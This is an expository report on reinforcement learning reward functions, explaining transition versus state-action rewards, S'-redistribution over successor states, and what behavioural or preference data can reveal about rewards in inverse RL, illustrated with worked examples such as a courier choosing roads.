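# State, State-Action and Transition Rewards, and Redistribution over Successor States

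## The three forms of reward and how behaviour depends on them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and a reward function determines it. Whoever writes this function must decide whether the reward depends only on the program's current situation, on the situation and the action taken, or on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. This choice is close to a matter of notation for someone computing good behaviour in one well-understood environment. It matters more to someone trying to infer the reward from observed behaviour, because the function's inputs affect how many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

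### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states and a set of actions (both finite in this report), the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent (the decision maker, whether a person or a program) is in some state s, chooses an action a, and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the dynamics. They depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is a requirement on the states, each of which must include every fact about the past that affects the future.

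A run of an MDP produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and the return combines them into a single number:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even if the process never stops. To fit tasks that end into the same formula, Sutton and Barto treat the end as a terminal state that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, allow only one action in such a state, which is to do nothing.

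A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Its value function V^π(s) is the average return from state s onwards under that policy. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much the average return changes if the agent takes a once and then follows the policy, instead of following the policy from the start. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and V⋆, Q⋆ and A⋆ denote its value function, Q-function and advantage.

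The textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) gives an example in which Sam, who is either healthy or sick, decides each weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is healthy, partying gives a reward of 10 and relaxing gives 7, but Sam stays healthy with probability 0.7 after partying and 0.95 after relaxing. When Sam is sick, partying gives 2 and relaxing gives 0, and Sam recovers with probability 0.1 after partying and 0.5 after relaxing. With γ = 0.8, the optimal Q-values in the healthy state are 35.71 for partying and 35.10 for relaxing; in the sick state they are 22.0 and 23.81. The optimal policy is therefore to party when healthy and relax when sick, even though partying gives the higher immediate reward in both states. The advantage of partying while sick is −1.81, because Sam gains 2 points now but loses 3.81 points of future return.

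### What the reward may depend on

Sam's reward depends on the state and the action, so it is a state-action reward, r(s,a). If Sam's enjoyment depended only on health, with 7 points for a healthy weekend and 0 for a sick one, the reward would be state-only, r(s). The most general of the three forms is the transition reward, R(s,a,s'), which can also depend on the next state.

A second example from Poole and Mackworth requires this widest form. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid tries to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1, and it loses a point whenever it bumps into the outer wall. The robot has hit the wall exactly when it ends the step in the square where it began, so the penalty depends on both the starting and ending squares. The starting square and the attempted move do not determine the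 penalty, because the same attempt can end in a bump or in a new square.

Each narrower form is a special case of the wider ones. A state-action reward is a transition reward that takes the same value for every s', and a state-only reward is a state-action reward that takes the same value for every a. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise describe the narrower forms as functions that are constant in their last argument or arguments.

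A state-only reward depends on the current state, in which the agent acts. A reward for arriving in a state depends on the next state s', so it counts as a transition reward even if it is written with a single argument. When the reward is random even for a fixed triple (s,a,s'), Sutton and Barto define the reward of the triple as the mean of the possible rewards.

### Why a planner needs only the average

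Every transition reward has an expected reward, which is its average over next states under the dynamics:

r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') | s,a] = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s'),

where the sum runs over all next states s'. On an ordinary square at the right-hand edge of the robot's grid, away from the corners, an attempt to move right hits the wall with probability 0.7 and so has an expected reward of −0.7. Each of the other three moves has an expected reward of −0.1.

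A planner who knows the dynamics can discard R and keep only r. To see why, start from the equation that links the Q-function to the value function:

Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s') | s,a].

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the right-hand side splits in two:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V^π(s') | s,a].

The transition reward R now enters only through its average, r(s,a). The second term does not reintroduce R, because V^π is an average of Q^π over the policy's actions, and for γ below 1 these equations have exactly one solution. Two transition rewards with the same expected reward therefore give every policy the same Q-function and the same value, and they have the same optimal policies. For example, value iteration, the standard planning algorithm, starts from an arbitrary guess V and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the largest value, over all actions, of r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a],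 which depends on r and P but not otherwise on R. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) accordingly remark in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that transition rewards add no generality in a fixed MDP.

The word "fixed" matters in that remark because the same R produces a different average r when P changes. Puterman and Chan also limit the formula to criteria based on expected rewards. A planner who wants above all to avoid a disastrous run has to know which individual rewards can occur, which the mean does not show. An agent that does not know P cannot compute r in advance and has to estimate it from the rewards it receives.

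The wide form can also be converted to the narrow ones without averaging. *Exercise 17.6* in AIMA-exercises, a collection built around Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, is to convert an MDP with R(s,a,s') into a different MDP with r(s,a), and then into one with r(s), so that the optimal policies correspond. Skalse and colleagues mention that adding auxiliary states makes this possible. This method preserves the detail that averaging loses, but it changes the MDP, and an observer may have no data about the auxiliary states.

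### Soft-optimal policies

A strictly optimal policy reveals little about the reward because it typically picks one action in each state, regardless of how much better that action is. Sam parties when healthy because partying is better by 0.61, and would do the same if it were better by 60. Much of the theory about inferring rewards therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, also called the maximum causal entropy policy, which takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones.

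The soft-optimal policy maximises the average discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)). The entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The positive number λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus.

The form of the policy follows from a short calculation. Take a single state in which action a is worth x(a), and look for probabilities q(a) that maximise Σ q(a)x(a) + λH(q). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this for λ = 1 with a Lagrange multiplier η, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. For general λ, the condition for a maximum is

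x(a) − λ log q(a) − λ − η = 0,

so q(a) is proportional to exp(x(a)/λ). The maximum itself comes to λ log Σ exp(x(a)/λ), a smoothed version of the largest x(a). In a full MDP the worth of an action includes what happens later, and the soft Q-function Q^λ takes the place of x:

Q^λ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V^λ(s') | s,a], with V^λ(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q^λ(s,b)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp(Q^λ(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q^λ(s,b)/λ),

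where both sums run over all actions b. The last line is the softmax formula. A transition reward again affects the policy only through r.

Cao and colleagues note that under this formula every action has positive probability, and that adding a constant to the reward everywhere does not change the policy. A larger λ makes the action probabilities more even, and as λ shrinks to zero the policy approaches a strictly optimal one. Other authors, including Skalse and colleagues, write β for 1/λ. Skalse and colleagues also treat the related Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal advantage A⋆ and so evaluates each action as if the agent were going to act optimally afterwards.

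Economists derived the softmax from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always picks the best action given random shocks to each action's payoff that the observer cannot measure. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the resulting policy is identical to the soft-optimal policy with λ = 1.

### The courier example

A courier at a depot has one parcel to deliver and can take one of two roads. The short road usually leads to a delivery but may end in a puncture. The long road is safe, but the courier earns less on it.

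| Road | Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Delivered | 0.8 | 10 |
| Short | Puncture | 0.2 | −20 |
| Long | Delivered | 1 | 3 |

Both outcomes are terminal. The reward is a transition reward in the full sense because it varies with the outcome on the short road and with the choice of road when the outcome is a delivery.

The expected reward of the short road is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and that of the long road is 3. Both roads lead to terminal states, so these are also the Q-values. An optimal courier always takes the short road, and the long road has an advantage of −1. A soft-optimal courier takes the short road with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), about 0.73, when λ = 1, and with probability about 0.55 when λ = 5. These results depend on the rewards of 10 and −20 only through their expected value of 4.

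The table has no row for a puncture on the long road because that transition has probability zero under the dynamics. Sutton and Barto likewise put a dash in place of the reward for impossible transitions in their table for a can-collecting robot. The reward for such a transition could be any number without changing r.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour, given an assumption about how an agent turns rewards into actions. The early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies a key difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits the same optimal policy.

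Invariance classes make that difficulty precise. They are defined relative to an object that can be computed from a reward function, such as its Q-function, its soft-optimal policy or a ranking of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues count two reward functions as equivalent when this object is exactly the same for both, which sorts all reward functions into classes. Unlimited data about the object can identify the class that contains the true reward, but cannot narrow it down any further.

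In the courier's case, the Q-function stays the same if a short-road delivery pays 5 and a puncture 0, with the long road still paying 3. The short road's expected reward is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, so the new reward is in the same class as the old one, even though a puncture no longer carries a penalty. This kind of change is a redistribution over successor states. The class for the soft-optimal policy with λ known to be 1 is larger, since that policy depends only on the gap between the two roads' expected rewards. Adding 1 to every reward in the original table gives 11, −19 and 4, with averages of 5 and 4, and the courier behaves as before. The strictly optimal policy stays the same as long as the short road's average exceeds the long road's.

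The class also depends on which reward functions one admits as candidates. Among state-action rewards, the payments of 10 and −20 and the payments of 5 and 0 are the same reward, r = 4 for the short road, and the Q-function determines it uniquely. Results about what can be inferred about rewards from behaviour are therefore hard to compare without knowing which form of reward each one uses, and the literature has never settled on one. Sutton and Barto define both r(s,a) and R(s,a,s'), and Puterman and Chan do too, leaving the choice to the application. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) follows Russell and Norvig in using the simpler state-only form.

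Early work on inferring and modifying rewards divides in the same way. Cao and colleagues note that Ng and Russell assumed state-only rewards in 2000. A year earlier, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had used transition rewards. Its subject is potential shaping, a way of adding reward that leaves optimal policies intact. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, writes its reward as a function of state, action and next state. Much later theory, including that of Cao and colleagues and Kang, uses the state-action form, whereas Skalse and colleagues chose transition rewards. A theorem in the state-action form can at best recover the courier's 4 and 3, and leaves open whether a puncture loses the courier 20 points or none.

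## Redistribution over successor states

Skalse and colleagues use the name S'-redistribution for changes like the one in the courier's payments from 10 and −20 to 5 and 0. S' stands for the next state, or successor state. S'-redistribution accounts for everything about a transition reward that a Q-function does not determine, which is more than half of the numbers in the reward function when there are three or more states.

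### The definition

Fix the dynamics P, and let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions. S'-redistribution of R₁ produces R₂ if

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')] for every state s and action a,

where the next state S' has the distribution P(·|s,a). Any change to a reward function therefore counts, as long as it keeps the expected reward of every state-action pair. The condition involves the dynamics but not the discount factor, the policy or the starting state. Two rewards can be redistributions of each other in one environment and not in another.

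Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, speak of two rewards that differ by S'-redistribution. This relation is symmetric because it requires the two rewards to have equal averages, so if R₂ is a redistribution of R₁, then R₁ is a redistribution of R₂. Two redistributions in a row also amount to a single one. Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis with the same title, concludes from these properties that S'-redistribution sorts all reward functions into equivalence classes.

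### Three pay schemes for the courier

The following three schemes for the short road belong to one class, provided that the long road pays 3 in each.

| Delivery | Puncture | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 8 |

The courier behaves the same under all three schemes, even though the last one pays for the short road only when there is a puncture. Someone who sees only which road the courier chooses therefore cannot tell whether the courier dreads punctures or hopes for them. The standard deviations differ because the schemes pay differently for individual journeys, so a courier who cared about risk would not be indifferent between them. An observer with some other kinds of data could also distinguish the schemes.

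If the reward is x for a delivery and y for a puncture, the class contains every pair with 0.8x + 0.2y = 4, or y = 20 − 4x. Each point added to the delivery reward lowers the puncture reward by 4 points, because deliveries are four times as likely. If punctures happened once in a thousand journeys, each point added to the delivery reward would lower the puncture reward by 999 points. A small change in the reward for a common outcome can thus offset a very large change in the reward for a rare one, leaving the expected reward the same.

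### Equal averages give equal Q-functions

Two transition rewards with the same expected reward give every policy the same Q-function, provided that the Bellman equation, which links each Q-value to the ones that follow, has only one solution. The proof of uniqueness is short. Let R₂ be a redistribution of R₁, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the Q-functions of a policy π under the two rewards. Because the expected rewards are equal, both Q-functions solve the same equation,

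Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(S',A')],

where r is the shared expected reward and A' is the action that π chooses in the next state. Subtracting the equation for Q₂ from the equation for Q₁ cancels the reward and leaves a condition on the gap G = Q₁ − Q₂:

G(s,a) = γE[G(S',A')].

Let M be the largest absolute value of G over all state-action pairs. An average of numbers between −M and M also lies between −M and M, so the absolute value of G(s,a) is at most γM for every pair. This includes the pair at which the absolute value equals M, so M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be zero, and Q₁ = Q₂.

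The expected return of π is an average of its Q-values over starting states and first actions, so redistribution preserves it too. The argument does not depend on the choice of π, so it holds for every policy.

### The Q-function gives back the averages and no more

The Bellman equation also works in the other direction. Moving the future term to the left gives

E[R(s,a,S')] = Q^π(s,a) − γE[Q^π(S',A')].

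The right-hand side depends only on the Q-function, the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, so these determine the expected reward of every state-action pair. Two transition rewards with the same Q^π therefore have the same expected rewards, which means they differ by S'-redistribution.

Sam's weekends provide a check. The optimal Q-value of partying while healthy was 35.71, and the values of the healthy and sick states were 35.71 and 23.81. Partying keeps Sam healthy with probability 0.7, so the expected reward is

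35.71 − 0.8 × (0.7 × 35.71 + 0.3 × 23.81) ≈ 10,

which is the number in the original example. The calculation cannot reveal whether Sam enjoys the party equally in every case. A reward of 13 if Sam stays healthy and 3 if Sam falls sick also averages 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10.

Together, the two directions make up Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and colleagues: given an MDP and a policy, the policy's Q-function determines a transition reward up to S'-redistribution. The theorem extends to the optimal Q-function, which is the Q-function of any optimal policy. It also covers the soft Q-function, for which the rearranged equation is

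E[R(s,a,S')] = Q^λ(s,a) − γE[λ log Σ exp(Q^λ(S',b)/λ)],

with the sum running over actions b. All these Q-functions contain the same information about the reward. Even the Q-function of a very bad policy is enough to compute the expected rewards, and from them the Q-function of every other policy.

Redistributed rewards have the same Q-function, so anything computed from it, such as a soft-optimal policy, is the same for them too. The computation can discard information, so rewards with different Q-functions may also give the same result. This happens with expected returns. Skalse and Abate show that, in environments where the agent can reach every state, two rewards give every policy the same expected return from the start exactly when they differ by S'-redistribution combined with potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of states, and here Φ must average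 zero over the starting states.

Shaping can alter Q-values without affecting these returns. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can pass through a halfway station, where no episode starts and every visit lasts one step. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for each step into the station and subtracts 10 from the reward for each step out. The two changes cancel in every return from the start, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But all Q-values at the station fall by 10, so the change is not a redistribution.

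### Possible and impossible next states

S'-redistribution can change rewards in two ways. If an action has several possible next states, the reward for one of them can rise while the reward for another falls, as in the courier's three schemes. The reward for an impossible transition, such as a puncture on the long road, can take any value because it has zero weight in the average.

Skalse and colleagues use the term "mask" for a change that can alter the reward arbitrarily on a chosen set of transitions but leaves it unchanged on all others. A mask of impossible transitions is always an S'-redistribution.

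A transition is impossible if it has probability zero given state s and action a, and unreachable if no run from a starting state can include it. For example, if the courier never starts at a second depot and no road leads to it, journeys from that depot are unreachable but still possible. The Q-function has entries for the second depot too, and S'-redistribution must preserve the expected rewards there.

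In a deterministic environment, each action has exactly one possible next state, so the expected reward is the reward of that transition and cannot be redistributed across other outcomes. If the short road always led to a delivery and had an expected reward of 4, the reward for the delivery would have to be exactly 4. The Q-function therefore determines the reward of every possible transition, and only the values on impossible transitions remain free. Those values can matter only if the dynamics change and make the transitions possible.

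### The dimension of the class

A transition reward consists of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, one for each triple of state, action and next state. Let D be the difference between two reward functions. They differ by S'-redistribution exactly when

Σ P(s'|s,a) D(s,a,s') = 0 for every state s and action a,

where the sum runs over next states. If two functions D satisfy these equations, so does their sum, and so does any multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a linear space.

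Its dimension follows from counting equations. There is one equation for each state-action pair, which makes |S||A| in total. Each equation involves only the numbers that belong to its own pair, so no equation follows from the others, and none is empty because the probabilities sum to 1. Each equation removes one dimension, which leaves

|S||A||S| − |S||A| = |S||A|(|S| − 1).

Skalse and Abate state this as a proposition. They add that the rewards that differ from a given R by S'-redistribution form a copy of the space, shifted to pass through R. For the courier's two short-road payments, the copies are the parallel lines 0.8x + 0.2y = c, one for each expected reward c.

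With three states and two actions, the reward function has 18 numbers and the space has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 dimensions. The courier example also has 12 if its states are the depot, "delivered" and "punctured", and if both actions are available everywhere but have no effect in the two terminal states. If we don't yet apply the convention that terminal states give zero reward, the 12 dimensions divide as follows.

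| State and action | Possible next states | Dimensions from trading | Dimensions from impossible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, short road | Delivered, punctured | 1 | 1 |
| Depot, long road | Delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Delivered, two actions | Delivered | 0 | 4 |
| Punctured, two actions | Punctured | 0 | 4 |

The trade between deliveries and punctures accounts for one of the 12 dimensions, and impossible transitions account for the other 11. In Sam's case, either state of health can follow every combination of state and action, so no transitions are impossible and all 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 dimensions come from trading. In general, a state-action pair with k possible next states contributes k − 1 dimensions from trading and |S| − k from impossible transitions. The sum is always |S| − 1, so the dynamics affect only how many dimensions come from each source.

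The Q-function leaves a fraction (|S| − 1)/|S| of the transition reward undetermined, whatever the number of actions. This is one half for Sam, two thirds for the courier and 99 per cent for a grid of a hundred squares. With four moves, that grid's transition reward has 40,000 numbers, and the Q-function determines only 400 combinations of them. This is less of a problem than the proportion suggests, because most of the free numbers are rewards for jumps between distant squares, which the robot cannot make under the given dynamics.

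The changes made by potential shaping also form a linear space. S'-redistribution leaves every V^π unchanged, while shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so a change of both kinds must have Φ equal to zero everywhere. The two spaces therefore share only the zero function. Their sum is also a linear space, which *STARC* (2023) uses to select a single standard representative from each class of rewards.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

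S'-redistribution can only change how a reward varies with the next state. State-action rewards do not vary with the next state, so two state-action rewards that differ by S'-redistribution must be identical. To prove this, suppose that r₁ and r₂ are two such rewards. The average of each over next states is its value at (s,a), so the definition reduces to r₁(s,a) = r₂(s,a) for every state-action pair.

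The same holds for state-only rewards, which are a special case of state-action rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe this as S'-redistribution collapsing to the identity, which leaves every reward unchanged. The Q-function therefore determines the reward uniquely among state-action rewards. Among state-only rewards, the value function of a known policy is enough, because r(s) = V^π(s) − γE[V^π(S')], where the expectation is over both the policy's action in s and the next state.

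Every class of transition rewards contains exactly one state-action reward, which is the expected reward. In the courier's class, this reward is 4 for the short road and 3 for the long road, whatever happens on the way. The class contains no state-only reward, because such a reward would have to be the same for both roads.

An analyst who assumes the state-action form gets a unique answer because each class contains only one reward of that form. Skalse and colleagues caution that this assumes the true reward does not depend on the next state, which may or may not be warranted. Under this assumption, a puncture on the short road is worth 4 points, even if the courier really loses 20 points for it.

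### Redistribution over time

The phrase "reward redistribution" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) studies tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Its method, return decomposition, divides the return of an episode (a complete run from start to finish) among the episode's steps, so that the actions responsible receive the reward sooner. The method assumes no discounting, so moving reward between steps does not change the return.

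Their example is a watchmaker deciding whether to repair and sell a watch. The sale price is known, but the decision also depends on the costs of the repair and the later delivery. If the repair costs 20 and the delivery costs 10, the watchmaker can count the delivery cost as part of the repair, which changes the reward for the repair step from −20 to −30 and the reward for the delivery step from −10 to 0. The total is still −30, but the watchmaker can now judge the repair from its immediate reward alone.

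This is not an S'-redistribution, because the expected reward of the repair has changed. Redistribution over time keeps the total reward of each episode but changes the expected rewards of individual steps. S'-redistribution keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair but can change an episode's total. For example, a journey that ends in a puncture is worth −20 in one of the courier's schemes and 20 in another. Neither operation is a special case of the other. The courier's journey has only one step, so its reward cannot be moved to another step. In a deterministic environment, S'-redistribution cannot change the reward of any possible transition, but reward can still be moved between steps of an episode.

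The two kinds of redistribution also affect Q-values differently. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution over time preserves the optimal policies, but not necessarily the Q-function. They look for a redistribution that leaves no expected reward for later steps. Each step's expected reward then equals its original Q-value minus that of the previous step. The new Q-values differ from the old ones by an amount that depends on the state, while the advantages stay the same. The new reward may also depend on the previous state and action, which none of the three forms of reward allows.

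The method is meant to speed up learning. A neural network predicts the return of an episode from its sequence of states and actions, and the change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that the method learned exponentially faster than several established methods, including reward shaping.

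Later methods divide the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share, and another that fits a reward for each state-action pair so that the rewards in an episode add up to roughly its return. All of these methods assign reward to steps that occurred in an episode, whereas S'-redistribution moves reward between possible outcomes of the same step, only one of which can occur.

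### Averaging out random rewards

The model represents a reward that is random even for a fixed triple (s,a,s') only by its mean. For example, if a delivery on the short road pays 5 or 15 with equal probability, replacing this with a fixed payment of 10 leaves each policy's expected return unchanged. Skalse and colleagues describe this as an invariance similar to S'-redistribution, except that the average is over the possible rewards of one transition instead of over next states.

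For the courier, the first average replaces the payments of 5 and 15 with their mean of 10, and the second combines the 10 for a delivery with the −20 for a puncture to give 4. The distinction matters only if an observer records whether there was a puncture, because from the road and the payment alone, the short road looks like a single lottery with a mean of 4. The mean payment for a delivery does not depend on how often deliveries succeed, so it stays at 10 if punctures become more common, whereas the average of 4 holds only while punctures have probability 0.2.

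Restricting the reward to states and actions removes S'-redistribution but not this other ambiguity, since many lotteries have a mean of 4. The ambiguity does not matter when the agent maximises expected return. Skalse and colleagues note that it can matter in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where the objective depends on more than the mean, and leave that case to future work.

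## Which data and objectives can detect a redistribution

The courier's three schemes for the short road share an average reward of 4 but give different rewards for individual journeys. With the delivery reward written first and the puncture reward second, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 144 for the original scheme (10, −20), 0 for (4, 4) and 64 for (0, 20). Data about individual journeys can therefore distinguish reward functions that the courier's choice of road cannot, and so can an objective that depends on how widely the rewards vary. Rewards for impossible transitions stay hidden whatever the data, so the open question is which data reveal a shift of reward between outcomes that do occur.

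### Exact returns

Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing the exact return of every complete run from a starting state leaves two things undetermined: the rewards of unreachable transitions, and potential shaping with a potential Φ of zero at every starting state. Such shaping doesn't change the returns because its terms cancel along a run. Each step adds γΦ(s') and the next step subtracts it, so the run's return changes only by −Φ(s₀), which is zero.

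To see that nothing else escapes, let R and R' give the same return G = G' to every complete run. Take a state s that the agent can reach by some opening ζ of n steps, and let ξ be any continuation from s. Then

G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) = G'(ζ) + γⁿG'(ξ),

so the gap G(ξ) − G'(ξ) equals (G'(ζ) − G(ζ))/γⁿ, whatever the continuation. Call this gap Φ(s). The reward of a transition is the return from s minus γ times the return from s', and substituting the gaps gives R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The two rewards differ by shaping.

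The only reward change that is both shaping and a redistribution between reachable outcomes is zero, so exact returns are enough to detect every nonzero redistribution of this kind. This is obvious in the courier's case, where each journey has one step and its return is the payment.

### Noisy comparisons

People find it hard to put a number on a run, so many methods show a person two runs, or parts of runs, and ask which is better. A common model of the answers, which Skalse and colleagues adopt, is Boltzmann noise. The person chooses ζ₂ over ζ₁ with probability

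exp(βG(ζ₂)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Mistakes are also rarer when the returns are further apart.

A trajectory fragment is a finite stretch of a run. The shortest fragment is a single state with no action, and its return is 0. Let p be the probability that the person prefers the single transition (s,a,s') to this empty fragment. Then

p = exp(βR(s,a,s')) / (1 + exp(βR(s,a,s'))),

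and solving for the reward gives

R(s,a,s') = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 0.1, a person who shares the courier's original rewards prefers a short-road delivery to the empty fragment with probability 0.73, and a puncture to the empty fragment with probability 0.12. The formula converts these probabilities into rewards of 10 and −20. If the rewards had been 5 and 0, the probabilities would have been 0.62 and 0.5. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward of every possible transition.

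The derivation needs the exact value of p, which would require infinitely many answers about the same pair. With β = 1, the person would prefer the puncture about once in 485 million comparisons, so a realistic data set would show only that punctures are worse than nothing. The derivation also needs exactly this kind of noise. If the person instead erred 10 per cent of the time whatever the stakes, p would be 0.9 for every positive reward, and the formula would give all those rewards the same value. If the assumed β is wrong, every inferred reward is off by the same factor.

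The empty fragment fixes the absolute level of the reward, but it is not needed to detect a redistribution. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that without discounting, comparisons between fragments of equal length cannot detect a constant added to every reward. Adding a nonzero constant to all outcomes of an action changes the action's average reward, so it is not a redistribution.

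Noisy comparisons of complete runs reveal differences between returns, but not a constant added to every return. They can also detect any redistribution of reward between reachable successor states. They cannot detect potential shaping that uses the same potential at every starting state, or changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

### Comparisons without noise

Perfectly reliable answers contain less information because they give the order of the returns but not the distances between them. Under the original scheme, a short-road delivery beats the long road, which beats a puncture, because 10 > 3 > −20. The payments of 5 and 0 produce the same order, as does every redistribution that pays more than 4.25 for a delivery. The schemes (4, 4) and (0, 20) produce different orders, so noiseless comparisons detect some redistributions and miss others. Including the empty fragment rules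 out (5, 0), where a puncture has the same return as the empty fragment, but not (6, −4).

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds on how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the order of fragments is known. At a minimum, the reward can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the order. At most, it can be changed in any way that preserves the ranking of the transitions and the set of transitions worth zero. The environment determines how much ambiguity remains between these bounds. Suppose an agent with a single state can press a button for a reward of 1 or pull a lever for a reward of 1 + γ. Two presses have the same return as one pull, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. The courier's journeys contain no such tie, so only their ranking and their position relative to zero matter.

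Noiseless comparisons can also fail to identify the best action, even though every redistribution preserves it. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action either wins some positive amount or loses 10, with equal probability. Whatever the size of the win, winning is preferred to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome is preferred to losing. But the risky action is optimal if the win is 11 and not if it is 9.

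### Choices between lotteries

Choices between lotteries can supply the missing distances without any noise. A lottery here is a probability distribution over complete runs, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) makes the same distinction, using preferences over single trajectories in the deterministic case and over distributions of trajectories when chance is involved.

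Suppose someone can choose between the long road, which is worth 3, and a lottery that gives a puncture with probability q and a short-road delivery otherwise. Under (10, −20) the lottery is worth 10 − 30q, so it beats the long road if q is below about 0.23. Under (5, 0) it wins if q is below 0.4, and under (0, 20) it wins only if q is above 0.15. The short road itself has q = 0.2, where all three schemes give a value of 4. Lotteries separate the schemes only because they can mix the outcomes in proportions that the road does not offer.

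Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries do not distinguish rewards that differ only by positive scaling, by shaping with the same potential at every starting state, or in the rewards of unreachable transitions. Scaling combined with shaping can occasionally imitate a redistribution, but only if all actions in each reachable state are equally good. If the long road had a return of 4, halving the returns of 10, −20 and 4 and adding 2 would give 7, −8 and 4. The short road would still average 4, and no choice between lotteries would change. If the long road has a return of 3, preserving the two averages of 4 and 3 fixes both the scale and the level.

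| Data | What they leave undetermined | Do they expose a trade between reachable outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with Φ = 0 at starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal Φ at starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions; positive scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps ranks and zeros | Sometimes |
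| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least positive scaling, shaping with equal Φ at starting states, and unreachable transitions | Sometimes |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | Positive scaling; shaping with equal Φ at starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes, unless all actions are equally good |

### What people judge when they compare

All of these results assume that people judge a run by its return. For fragments, this is the partial return model, which scores a fragment by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues object that this model credits luck, because it can favour buying a lottery ticket if the ticket wins. They propose scoring fragments by regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it the cumulative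 advantage, ΣA⋆(s,a).

Advantages are computed from the Q-function, so no redistribution can change them. Comparing the courier's journeys by advantage gives the short road a score of 0 and the long road −1, whether or not there was a puncture.

Another score, the change in expected return, includes the outcomes again. It adds the fragment's total reward to the optimal value of its last state and subtracts the optimal value of its first state. Redistribution doesn't change those optimal values, so any change in the fragment's total reward changes the score. The table omits discounting.

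| Score | Reward scheme | Short road, delivered | Short road, puncture | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | (10, −20) | 10 | −20 | 3 |
| Partial return | (0, 20) | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Cumulative advantage | Either | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Change in expected return | (10, −20) | 6 | −24 | −1 |
| Change in expected return | (0, 20) | −4 | 16 | −1 |

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes the regret model as having more desirable identifiability properties than partial return. That is true if the aim is to recover optimal policies, which is how Knox and colleagues define identifiability. They prove that regret comparisons achieve this even without noise. However, noisy comparisons by partial return can reveal the reward of a puncture, which regret comparisons cannot.

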